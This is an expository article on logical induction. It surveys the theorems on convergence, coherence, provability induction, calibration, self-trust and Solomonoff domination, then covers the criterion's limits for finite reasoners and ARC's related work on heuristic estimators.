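Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner with logical uncertainty. They designed their criterion to secure only two of these, that a program can compute the beliefs and that nobody can exploit them in practice. They then prove that ten of the others follow. Most of the proofs suppose that a market lacks the property and describe an efficient trader that would exploit that market.

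The results hold for every logical inductor, including LIA, as long as the theory behind the deductive process is consistent. Here, that theory is Peano arithmetic. The traders below buy and sell abruptly, and the full proofs replace each abrupt switch with a gradual one.

### Where the prices settle

The price of every sentence φ converges, so the limit

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$$

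always exists. Suppose instead that the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. It has to avoid ever holding more than one share. If it bought 10 shares on the first swing, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third, it would gain on every swing, but its possible losses would grow without limit, and that does not count as exploiting the market.

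The limiting prices are also coherent, which means that they obey the laws of probability:

- If the axioms prove φ, then $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi)=1$.
- If the axioms refute φ, then $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi)=0$.
- If the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true, then $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi\lor\psi)=\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi)+\mathbb{P}_\infty(\psi)$.

If the third rule failed, φ and ψ might settle at 30 cents each and "φ or ψ" at 50 cents. A trader would wait until the prices had nearly settled and the deductive process had ruled out the case where both are true. Every day after that, it would buy a share of "φ or ψ" for 50 cents and sell one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 60 cents. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, so it would gain about 10 cents a day.

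Coherence is desirable, but it rules out uncertainty about anything the axioms prove. Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), an introduction for mathematicians, explains that a coherent assignment over Peano arithmetic can be uncertain only about which of the many structures that satisfy the axioms is the real system of whole numbers. Every digit of π is the same in all of these structures, so a coherent assignment is certain of each digit. The limiting beliefs are therefore logically omniscient, and no bounded reasoner ever holds them.

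Getting every theorem right in the limit is also easy. A program can price every sentence at zero and raise the price to one dollar when it finds a proof. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), an earlier paper from the same group, discusses the requirement that a reasoner at stage $n$ be certain of every theorem with a proof of length $n$ or less. This requirement doesn't constrain beliefs about other sentences, so until the reasoner runs a program, it could be certain both that the program will print 0 and that it will print 1. Logical induction is interesting mainly for what it requires of prices before proofs are found.

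### Ahead of the proofs

Take a list of sentences $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ and call it efficient if a program can write down the $n$th sentence in a number of steps polynomial in $n$. Only the writing has to be quick. Proving the sentence may take far longer. The main theorem about such lists is provability induction:

$$\text{if every } \varphi_n \text{ is provable, then } \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)\to 1$$

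If the axioms refute every sentence on the list, the prices $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ go to 0. Each is the price of the $n$th sentence on the $n$th day, when its refutation may still be thousands of years away.

Suppose a program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but arithmetic cannot prove this as a general rule. For each $n$, the claim "on input $n$, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is short and can be proved by running the program. For large enough $n$, a logical inductor assigns this claim a probability near 1 by day $n$, however slow the program is.

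If the inductor did not learn the pattern, a trader could buy one share of $\varphi_n$ on a day when its price was below 95 cents, hold it until the deductive process listed $\varphi_n$, collect the dollar and start again. The trader never has more than 95 cents at risk. Its waits may get longer, but each one ends, so its gains have no limit. The proof works for arbitrarily slow programs because it doesn't depend on how long the gains take to arrive. For the same reason, it doesn't bound how long the inductor takes to learn the pattern.

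Garrabrant and colleagues compare the list to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs, and the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who checked them. After enough formulas had held up, Hardy could trust new ones he could not verify. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner who is certain of every sentence also satisfies the first half of the theorem. The second half, about refutable sentences, excludes that reasoner.

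Pairing the $n$th sentence with the $n$th day is arbitrary. If a list is efficient, so is the list of its sentences numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The inductor therefore also learns to price sentence number $n^2$ correctly by day $n$. A further theorem shows that the inductor retains what it has learned. If the limiting prices of the sentences on an efficient list follow an efficiently computable pattern, then the price of $\varphi_n$ stays close to that pattern on every day from day $n$ on, with an error that shrinks as $n$ grows.

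### A tenth for each digit

Provability induction doesn't apply when a list mixes true and false sentences that no quick method can tell apart. A sensible reasoner then assigns probabilities based on how often such sentences are true. For example, it gives a probability of about 10 percent that a digit of π too far out to compute is a 7.

A program can calculate the $n$th digit of π in a number of steps polynomial in $n$, so efficient traders can work out the answer by day $n$, and the price has to follow it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use digit number Ack($n$,$n$) in their example instead. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4,4) has more digits than there are atoms in the visible universe.

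To a reasoner, a list looks random if no usable way of selecting sentences from it changes the share that are true. Let $w_i$ be a number between 0 and 1 that says how strongly a selection rule picks sentence $i$. The rule may depend on market prices, but it has to be efficient and continuous in the prices, like a trader, and its weights must add up to infinity. Let $\text{Thm}(\varphi_i)$ be 1 if $\varphi_i$ is provable and 0 if it is refutable. The list is pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if, for every such rule,

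$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\text{Thm}(\varphi_i)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}=p$$

The theorem is that $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)\to p$ for every efficient list of this kind. If the price of the claims about sevens kept dropping to 7 cents or less, a trader could buy them whenever it did. The trader's way of choosing claims is a selection rule, so about a tenth of the claims it buys would pay out. For every thousand shares, it would spend at most 70 dollars and collect about 100.

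The trader must also limit its unsettled bets to one share in total, but checking which bets are settled can take too long for an efficient trader. It therefore runs each check for only $n$ steps on day $n$ and treats the bet as open until a check finishes. Provability induction is a special case of this theorem, because 100 percent of the sentences in any selection from a list of theorems are true.

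The 10 percent figure for π rests on the assumption that no efficient rule can pick out digits that are sevens more or less than a tenth of the time. As Yuan noted, it was still an open problem in 2016 whether all digits of π are equally frequent in the long run.

Another kind of guarantee concerns calibration. If the inductor prices sentences on an efficient list of decidable claims near 80 cents infinitely often, then 80 percent of those sentences are true in the long run, provided that the share settles down. It may not settle if the sentences come in clusters. For example, sentence 1 could be true if a certain remote digit of π is even, the next 10 sentences all true if a second remote digit is even, the next 100 all true if a third is even, and so on. Each cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones together, so when it ends, around 90 percent of the sentences so far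 share its truth value. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should say 50 percent every time, and will almost always look badly calibrated.

Garrabrant and colleagues handle such cases with a broader definition of pseudorandomness, which considers only selection rules that spread their picks out over time. Under this definition, the inductor's prices for the clusters go to 50 cents, again assuming that the digits are hard to predict. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the prices have no average bias on any selection for which a polynomial-time program can compute the earlier answers before the next prediction is due.

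### Relations between sentences

Much of what people know about hard questions consists of links between them. Suppose that for every $n$ the axioms prove that exactly one of $k$ sentences is true, as with the claims that the program above prints 0, prints 1 and prints 2. If a program can write these groups down efficiently, then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n^1)+\dots+\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n^k)\to 1$$

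If the three claims cost 50, 40 and 30 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of the claims is true, and the trader will have to pay a dollar for that share, so it keeps 20 cents whatever the program prints.

The same holds for any relation that can be written as a linear inequality between truth values. If exactly three of every seven sentences are true, the seven prices come to add up to about 3, even before anyone can tell which three are true. If one program's crash always makes a second program print 0, the price of "the second prints 0" becomes at least as high as the price of "the first crashes". New information about one sentence can therefore change the prices of many others. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as a form of approximate coherence that applies before the limit. It seems to be their most useful theorem for a reasoner that has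 to act before its calculations finish.

Mathematicians also rely on looser connections. In a comment on Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield gave the example of the Poincaré conjecture. Experts had no settled view on it until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture and found independent evidence for that one. Corfield doubted that logical induction had much to offer on such judgments. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of Garrabrant's co-authors, replied that an inductor learns any analogy that an efficient program can state as two lists of sentences, $\varphi_n$ and $\psi_n$. If $\varphi_n$ and $\psi_n$ usually have the same truth value, their prices end up close together, except where the inductor can predict better by pricing them differently. He added that whatever procedure mathematicians use for creative leaps is presumably a polynomial-time algorithm, so some trader uses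 it too.

The category theorist Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies come as pairs of matching lists. Benson-Tilsen's second argument doesn't depend on analogies having that form, but it shows only that a trader containing a mathematician's way of thinking is somewhere in the enumeration. That trader would be a very long program with a very small starting weight.

### Sentences that are never settled

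Some sentences have neither a proof nor a refutation. The inductor's limiting price for such a sentence is never 0 or 1:

$$\text{if the axioms do not refute } \varphi, \text{ then } \mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi)>0$$

and if they do not prove φ, then $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi)<1$. Garrabrant and colleagues call this non-dogmatism. If the price of such a φ sank toward zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, a third at 12.5 and so on. It would spend less than a dollar in all and own more and more shares, each worth a dollar in some plausible world.

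Giving each axiom a positive probability does not guarantee that a theory with infinitely many axioms gets one. A reasoner that gave each axiom of set theory an independent 50 percent chance would give all of them together a probability of zero. The inductor avoids this because, if a program can list sentences $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$ that are jointly consistent with the inductor's own axioms, there is a single $\varepsilon>0$ such that $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi_n)\ge\varepsilon$ for every $n$. If $\varphi_n$ is the claim that the first $n$ axioms of such a theory all hold, it follows that the limiting beliefs give the whole theory a positive probability.

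The Occam bounds show how far from 0 and 1 the price must stay. Let $\kappa(\varphi)$ be, roughly, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. For some constant $C>0$ and every φ that the axioms neither prove nor refute,

$$C\,2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}\ \le\ \mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi)\ \le\ 1-C\,2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}$$

This is the same preference for short programs as in Solomonoff's weights, although the criterion does not mention program length.

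These results all concern the limit. Setting all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero leaves it a logical inductor, because a trader can gain or lose only a finite amount on a single day. The same is true for any finite number of days. The criterion alone therefore guarantees nothing about the inductor's beliefs on any particular day.

The inductor can also take on new assumptions. Its price for φ given ψ is the usual ratio,

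$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi\mid\psi)=\frac{\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi\land\psi)}{\mathbb{P}_n(\psi)}$$

capped at 1. The cap is necessary because early prices can be absurd. If on day 17 "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 1 cent, the ratio is 1,200 percent. Even so, the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the axioms with ψ added, so every theorem above applies to them as well. This also works for an efficient list of assumptions, with one more added each day. One can start with an inductor for bare logic, condition it on the axioms of arithmetic, and obtain an inductor for arithmetic.

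### Why it cannot become certain of every true generalization

A reasoner that has checked a universal claim on more and more numbers might be expected to approach certainty in it. The logician Haim Gaifman stated a condition of this kind in 1964, and Hutter and others defended it in 2013. For a coherent probability $P$, it is that

$$P(\text{every } x \text{ has property } \psi)=\lim_{n\to\infty}P(\text{the numbers up to } n \text{ all have property } \psi)$$

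No computable method can satisfy both Gaifman's condition and coherence in the limit. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that a coherent probability over arithmetic that meets the condition must assign 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one.

The proof begins with properties that a finite calculation can check. If every number has such a property, each instance is provable and therefore has probability 1, so Gaifman's condition gives the universal claim probability 1. If some number lacks the property, that is provable too, and the universal claim gets probability 0. So every claim with a single "every" or "some" has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The same argument then covers claims that put another "every" or "some" in front of these, and so on for all of arithmetic. But Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of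 arithmetic can define which of its sentences are true. A formula can define any probabilities that a program can approximate in the limit, so no program can approximate these.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed at a MIRI workshop in July 2013 that a problem remains even if the condition is kept only for the simplest universal claims, those whose instances a finite calculation can check. An example is "This program never prints a 7 within its first $x$ steps, for every $x$". Their result, whose write-up MIRI's *New report* (2014) later announced, concerns computable beliefs that converge, satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, and approach certainty in every true claim of this simple kind. Such beliefs must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true claims of the next kind up, "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that …", which includes claims that a program halts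 on every input. As Garrabrant and colleagues put it, no computable process can approximate beliefs that are non-dogmatic, satisfy Gaifman's condition and are coherent even in a weak sense.

A logical inductor does not satisfy Gaifman's condition. By non-dogmatism, its price for a true but unprovable generalization converges to less than one dollar. In the earlier example of the program that always prints 0, 1 or 2, the inductor becomes nearly certain of each instance well before it could run the program, but it never becomes certain of the rule. This is because some structures that satisfy the axioms contain "nonstandard" numbers, larger than all the ordinary ones, for which the rule may fail, and the deductive process never rules out these structures.

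This looks like the right thing to give up, because the alternative is to approach certainty that some true statements are false. A reasoner that only runs finite calculations also needs the individual instances of a general rule more than the rule itself.

### Beliefs about its own theory

Whether arithmetic is consistent is a question of exactly this type. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. The inductor's limiting price for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" therefore lies strictly between 0 and 1. Its beliefs about proofs of limited length are much firmer. For every computable function $f$, however fast it grows,

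$$\mathbb{P}_n(\text{no proof of a contradiction has } f(n) \text{ or fewer symbols})\to 1$$

Each of these claims can be proved by checking all the short strings of symbols, so the result follows from provability induction. The inductor also comes to trust any other consistent theory in this way, including set theory, which is strong enough to prove that arithmetic is consistent.

A reasoner that assumes every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction would do as well on these claims, but it would do badly on an efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories whose contradictions are very hard to find. The inductor's price on day $n$ for "the $n$th theory is inconsistent" approaches 1 as $n$ grows, possibly long before anyone could find the contradiction.

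The inductor also learns patterns in whether programs halt. For an efficient list of programs, the price of "the $n$th program halts" goes to 1 if they all halt and to 0 if they all provably run forever. If they all run forever but arithmetic cannot prove it, the inductor stays unsure whether they ever halt. Its price for "the $n$th program halts within $f(n)$ steps" still goes to 0 for every computable $f$. This doesn't contradict Turing's proof that no program can decide in every case whether another program halts, because the inductor only has to be right about patterns eventually.

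### Beliefs about itself

A logical inductor is a program, so arithmetic can express claims about its prices. The introspection theorem covers claims of the form "today's price of $\varphi_n$ is between $a$ and $b$", for an efficient list of sentences $\varphi_n$. If the price of $\varphi_n$ is inside the range by more than a small margin, the inductor's price for the claim is close to 1. If it is outside the range by more than the margin, the price for the claim is close to 0. Both the margin and the error in the claim's price shrink to zero as $n$ grows. The theorem doesn't constrain the claim's price when the price of $\varphi_n$ is within the margin of $a$ or $b$. Sentences about their own price fall within this margin, as their prices converge to the threshold they mention.

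The theorems about future beliefs use expected values. For a quantity $X$ between 0 and 1, such as the output of a long computation, the expected value on day $n$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X)=\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\mathbb{P}_n\bigl(X>\tfrac{i}{n}\bigr)$$

On day 10, the inductor's expected value for $X$ is the average price of the ten claims "$X$ is above 0", "$X$ is above 0.1" and so on up to "$X$ is above 0.9". This average cannot exceed 1, whereas the more familiar method of multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding the results could give more than 1 if the inductor had not yet learned that $X$ has only one value.

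Let $f(n)$ be a later day than $n$, where $f$ is not too hard to compute. As $n$ grows, the difference between $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ and $\mathbb{E}_n(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n))$ goes to zero, so today's price approaches the price the inductor expects to set later. Ordinary probability theory has the same rule for new evidence. A detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of Miss Scarlet's guilt should already be convinced today. For a logical inductor, the rule also covers changes of belief that come from more calculation alone.

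One might want a stronger form of self-trust, in which the inductor defers to its later self in each particular case:

$$\mathbb{P}_n\bigl(\varphi\mid\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi)>p\bigr)\ \ge\ p$$

The rule that a logical inductor should trust its future beliefs does not hold for every sentence. Under this rule, if the inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95 percent sure of φ, it should now be at least 95 percent sure of φ on that supposition. For a counterexample, let φ be the sentence "the price of φ on day $f(n)$ will be below 50 cents", and suppose that the price on that day will be above 50 cents. Then φ is false, so its probability on that supposition should be 0, but the rule would require at least 0.5.

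What Garrabrant and colleagues prove instead uses a gradual condition. Let $\text{Ind}_\delta(x>p)$ be 0 when $x$ is at most $p$, rise in a straight line from there, and reach 1 when $x$ is $p+\delta$. Let $\mathbf{1}(\varphi)$ be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Then for an efficient list of sentences $\varphi_n$,

$$\mathbb{E}_n\bigl(\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot\text{Ind}_\delta(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p)\bigr)\ \gtrsim\ p\cdot\mathbb{E}_n\bigl(\text{Ind}_\delta(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p)\bigr)$$

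The symbol ≳ means that the left side may be smaller than the right only by an amount that goes to zero. Dividing both sides by the expectation on the right gives roughly the rule above, with "more than $p$" replaced by "more than $p$ by a visible amount". This division doesn't make sense if the inductor's expectation that it will become confident goes to zero, because both sides then go to zero and the theorem holds trivially.

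The troublesome sentence no longer causes a contradiction. With $\delta=0.01$ and $p=0.5$, the indicator hardly rises above 0, because the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, and both sides are near zero. With $p=0.48$, the indicator is 1 for every later price above 49 cents. This includes prices just under 50 cents, at which φ is true, and prices at or just over 50 cents, at which it is false. The inductor's current probability for φ is about 0.5, which is above the required 0.48. It can therefore trust its later beliefs in general and still disagree with them about a sentence whose truth depends on the exact later price.

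This may be the most distinctive result for a theory of embedded agents. AIXI has no hypothesis in which its own reasoning is a process in the world, while a logical inductor has accurate beliefs about its own reasoning, at least in the long run. However, the theorems concern only the accuracy of beliefs and do not show that an agent should trust its later self's choices.

### The link to Solomonoff induction

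The inductor can also predict strings of bits, as Solomonoff's predictor does. Add new symbols $b_1,b_2,\dots$ to the language, about which the axioms say nothing, and let $b_i$ mean that the $i$th bit is a 1. For a string $x$, let $\mathbb{P}_\infty(x)$ be the limiting price of the sentence that the first bits are exactly $x$. Then there is a constant $C>0$ such that for every string $x$,

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(x)>C\cdot M(x)$$

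where $M$ is the universal semimeasure. Mathematicians say that $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ dominates $M$.

This is enough to carry over Solomonoff's guarantee. If a program of $K$ bits generates the sequence, $M$ gives every initial part of it a probability of at least $2^{-K}$, so $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ gives it more than $C\,2^{-K}$. The probabilities that $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ assigns to the correct next bits multiply to this number. By the same calculation as for $M$, they fall short of 1 by amounts that total at most

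$$K\ln 2+\ln\frac1C$$

over all time. Solomonoff's bound is the first term. If $C$ were one in a million, the second term would add about 14. The theorem itself says only that $C$ is positive.

However, no constant makes $M$ dominate $\mathbb{P}_\infty$. To show this, we can number all the sentences of arithmetic and read the string of bits as a list of answers, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Some infinite strings are complete extensions of Peano arithmetic, which answer every question without contradicting the axioms or themselves. A program can list the conditions that such a string has to meet, and these conditions are consistent, so by the result about infinite lists, $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ gives a positive probability to all of them holding together.

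$M(x)$ is the chance that a universal computer prints a string beginning with $x$ when coin flips supply its program. $M$ gives the complete extensions zero probability, because otherwise a computer with a coin would have a positive chance of answering every question of arithmetic consistently, which is known to be impossible. $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ can therefore exceed $M$ by any factor on long enough strings.

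This is also why conditioning Solomonoff's predictor on more and more axioms of arithmetic doesn't give a theory of logical uncertainty. The joint probability of the axioms goes to zero as more are added, and conditioning divides by that probability, which can give unreasonable results.

Despite this advantage, $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ is harder to approximate than $M$. $M$ can be approximated from below, whereas $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ is only limit-computable, like Solomonoff's predictions of the next bit. Mercier and colleagues prove that no coherent probability over arithmetic can be approximated from below or from above, so none can do better than $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ in this respect. They consider limit-computability a weak substitute, because no finite amount of computing shows how close the current estimate is to the limit. As a next step, they suggest probabilities over "impossible worlds",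 which need not be consistent. The plausible worlds of logical induction are similar, since they may contradict arithmetic.

Domination holds only in the limit and fails on every day. LIA's belief state on day $n$ is a finite list, so it gives a price of zero to all but finitely many strings, whereas $M$ gives every string a positive probability, and no constant $C$ can raise a price of zero to match it. The guarantees for day $n$ come from the other kind of theorem, which describes patterns that a logical inductor's prices will follow by day $n$ once $n$ is large enough.

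A market that prices both webcam images and mathematical claims would combine the two kinds of prediction. But the theorems assume that a program generates everything the deductive process lists, and this may not be true of real webcam images. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that an inductor can be given one random bit a day, but do not develop the idea.

AIXI consists of a predictor and a planner, and logical induction matches the predictor. After unlimited computing time, a logical inductor's beliefs predict any sequence of bits at least as well as Solomonoff's mixture does, apart from a fixed total error, and they also cover arithmetic. A program can approximate both these beliefs and Solomonoff's mixture in the limit. Logical induction adds a guarantee that the inductor's daily beliefs come to follow efficiently computable patterns in mathematics before the proofs are found. The planner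 has no counterpart, because a logical inductor has no actions or rewards and does not choose which sentences to evaluate.

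## What logical induction does not settle about finite resources

The theorems about logical inductors describe how their beliefs behave eventually or in the limit. A reasoner with a deadline also needs to know how long that takes, and no program can work this out in general for a logical inductor over arithmetic.

### No computable deadline

Suppose there were a program $f$ that took a sentence φ and a margin $\varepsilon$ and returned a deadline. If φ is provable, its price stays above $1-\varepsilon$ on every day after $f(\varphi,\varepsilon)$. Garrabrant and colleagues show that anyone who had this program could find out whether any given sentence is provable, by running two searches side by side:

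- One search goes through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of φ.
- The other looks for a missed deadline, which is a day $n$ and a whole number $b$ with $n>f(\varphi,1/b)$ and $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)\le 1-1/b$.

If φ is provable, the proof search succeeds and no deadline is missed. If φ is not provable, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below 1. If that limit is 0.9, for example, the price eventually stays below 0.95, so the search for a missed deadline finds one with $b=20$. One of the searches always stops and gives the right answer. But no program can decide in every case whether a sentence of arithmetic is provable, so $f$ cannot exist.

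The lack of a computable deadline does not come from using market prices. A program that prices every sentence at zero until it finds a proof has no computable deadline either, because a deadline would limit how long it had to search.

LIA has a weaker guarantee, which limits how many mistakes it makes but not when it makes them. A trader's program can contain a provable sentence φ and the day on which the deductive process lists it. From that day on, the trader buys a share of φ whenever the price is 95 cents or less. It gains at least 5 cents each time and risks nothing, so a budget of one dollar is enough. Since the $k$th trader with that budget can gain less than $3\cdot2^{k+1}$ dollars in LIA, the price can be that low on fewer than $120\cdot2^k$ days after the trader starts buying. This limit is 122,880 days for the tenth trader on the list and about $10^{32}$ for the hundredth. A trader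 that stores a whole sentence and a date is probably much further down the list.

### Bad beliefs on any finite set of days

A logical inductor can have absurd prices on any finite number of days. This follows from a theorem called closure under finite perturbations. If two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is.

The proof has to deal with traders whose orders depend on old prices. Suppose a trader exploits the altered market. A new trader can run the same code with the altered prices written in, and use them in place of the real prices for those days. After the last altered day, it places the same orders in the original market as the old trader does in the altered one. The values of their holdings never differ by more than a fixed amount, so the new trader exploits the original market.

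A program that sets its prices at random until day $10^{100}$ and uses LIA's prices from then on is a logical inductor, although no machine would ever run it long enough to reach a sensible belief. A program that sets excellent prices up to that day and prices everything at zero afterwards is not a logical inductor. We therefore can't tell from any finite record of prices whether the program that produced them meets the criterion.

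Garrabrant and colleagues argue that logical inductors reason well because a trader could exploit any market that never learned an efficiently computable pattern. The argument is sound, but it only rules out prices that miss the pattern forever, so it gives no reason to trust a logical inductor's beliefs at any given time.

LIA's early prices depend on which traders come first on its list, and the definition of LIA leaves the order open. A well-chosen order might produce reasonable beliefs early on, but the theorems don't show that it would. To find out, one would have to study a particular program.

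### The cost of one day's prices

MarketMaker's brute-force search for prices quickly becomes enormous. With 100 traded sentences and only ten possible prices for each, there are $10^{100}$ combinations. The search must also become more precise over time, because the traders' permitted gain halves each day.

For each combination of prices, the published procedure also checks every way of making the sentences true or false, which is about $10^{30}$ ways for 100 sentences. This check is easy to speed up. MarketMaker allows any assignment of truth values, and the traders' gain is a sum with one term per sentence, so a program can pick the truth value that most favours the traders for each sentence separately. This shortcut doesn't work for Budgeter, whose plausible worlds have to obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It also doesn't reduce the number of price combinations.

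Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for LIA's running time, which they call "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which LIA lists the traders and the fractions it tries as prices. They expect a trade-off between the time an inductor takes to compute each day's prices and the number of days its beliefs take to settle, but leave the details open.

A logical inductor's prices must take more than polynomial time to compute, however well it is engineered. Any version fast enough to use would therefore be protected only against a weaker class of traders.

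### Choosing what to think about

LIA gives its user no way to direct more computation to a particular question. Someone who needs to know by Friday what a program will print can spend the week thinking about that program. LIA's prices on a given day cover only the sentences its traders deal in that day, so a user with a particular question has to wait for a trader that deals in it.

Logical induction lacks one of the properties that Garrabrant and colleagues wanted, which they call decision rationality. This is the ability to focus on the claims that matter for a decision and to reason about them as efficiently as the available computing power allows. Other researchers had studied this problem directly, including Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, whose 1991 work on metareasoning concerns algorithms that decide which calculation to do next.

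Garrabrant and colleagues imagine combining the two approaches. An algorithm with limited resources could use a partly trained logical inductor to identify which facts are likely to bear on its question, and sometimes decide that training the inductor further is the best use of its time. They call this idea purely speculative.

Logical induction also explains little about how to come up with new theories efficiently. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's equations long before Einstein found a theory that explained it, and most of his work was in coming up with that theory. A logical inductor can come to recognize a new pattern in old data, but only by going through all polynomial-time methods until it reaches one that detects the pattern.

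### A practical version that nobody seems to have tested

Garrabrant and colleagues suggested how a practical version might work. It would cover a limited subject and use a collection of traders that run in constant or linear time. It would replace the brute-force search for prices with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves the prices through many small adjustments. The researchers argued by analogy with Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable but resembles practical methods that combine many predictors and often work well. They wrote that whether their own method would learn to respect logical patterns was an empirical question.

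As of December 2026, there is no well-known test of the version with traders that need little computation, and no well-known faster variant of LIA. Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* directly implements the original algorithm. Its programmer wrote it to accompany a guide for software engineers and put simplicity before efficiency.

The package's example shows how poor early beliefs can be. After one update, the program gives "the sky is blue" a probability of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" a probability of 0, although the first sentence implies the second. After the next update, the two probabilities are swapped. The criterion allows this because it guarantees coherence only in the limit.

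Traders that use less computation would give a cruder inductor. Because this has not been tested, nobody knows how much of the remaining benefit would appear within a realistic number of days.

### Estimates from a given set of arguments

A group at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, began with the finite case. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a mathematical statement and a set of arguments about it, and returns a probability. A more general version estimates a quantity $X$ from arguments $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$:

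$$\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(X,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$$

The estimator is modeled on a proof checker, which takes a statement and a supposed proof. A proof checker establishes nothing about the statement until it receives a valid proof, whereas the estimator always gives a best guess, even with no arguments. It takes a set of arguments because one can overturn another. It doesn't have to find the arguments, so its user decides which question to work on and how much effort to put in.

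The arguments that interest Christiano and colleagues rely on a presumption of independence. If nothing is known about how $X$ and $Y$ are related, the estimate for $XY$ is the product of the estimates for $X$ and $Y$. For example, the presumption can be used to estimate the number of twin primes, pairs of primes $x$ and $x+2$, with $x$ between 10,000 and 10,100. A number of that size is prime with probability about $1/\ln 10{,}000$, or 0.109. If the primality of $x$ is independent of the primality of $x+2$, both are prime with probability 0.0118, so about 1.2 pairs should occur among 100 values of $x$.

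Further arguments change the estimate. If $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 2.4. But if $x$ is not a multiple of 3, $x+2$ is a multiple of 3 half the time rather than a third of the time, which lowers the estimate to 1.8. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes bring it down to about 1.6.

There are four such pairs, beginning with 10,007 and 10,009. The estimate of 2.4 was closer than the final 1.6, even though every correction was valid. Christiano and colleagues expect valid corrections to sometimes worsen the estimates of even the best estimator, so they do not require each new argument to improve the estimate.

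An estimate can also be completely wrong. The same reasoning predicts about 1.2 pairs of primes $x$ and $x+1$ in this range, and it gives a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs overall. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, and taking this into account reduces the estimated count to zero. The estimator's probabilities cover only the chance of a surprising count, not the possibility that someone will find a better argument. A probability of 1 from an estimator is therefore much weaker than a logical inductor's settled price of one dollar, which requires a proof.

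The method gives an answer to a single hard question, where logical induction guarantees nothing. SHA-256 is a standard procedure that scrambles data into 256 bits. Does any 256-bit input produce all zeros? Nobody can try all $2^{256}$ inputs. If the outputs behave like independent coin flips, the probability that at least one input does is

$$1-\bigl(1-2^{-256}\bigr)^{2^{256}}\approx 1-\frac1e\approx 63\%$$

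Christiano and colleagues also looked at a random sample from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 percent of them. They caution against taking this figure too seriously, because without a formal definition they cannot tell how often such arguments would support false conclusions.

### What the estimators still lack

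An estimator that handles these examples correctly has to be defined, and this is where the difficulty lies. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same constant.
- For any proof that a quantity is at least zero, there is an argument that keeps its estimate at or above zero, whatever other arguments are added.
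- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- Without a reason to think that two quantities are related, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all six requirements. They could state the requirements about irrelevant arguments and independence only informally, because there was no definition of when an argument is relevant or gives a reason to think that quantities are related.

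Simple methods for estimating hard-to-compute quantities fail. One method accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and guesses the midpoint. Let $A$ and $B$ be two hard-to-compute quantities that are each 0 or 1. If nobody can prove anything more about them, the midpoint rule estimates each of $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ at one half. These estimates add up to 2, but they should add up to 1, because exactly one of the four products is 1 and the rest are 0.

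*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This resembles the theorem that a logical inductor's current price approaches the price it expects to set later. Logical inductors provably satisfy their version of the property in the long run, but ARC still called the estimator a "hypothetical algorithm" when describing this work.

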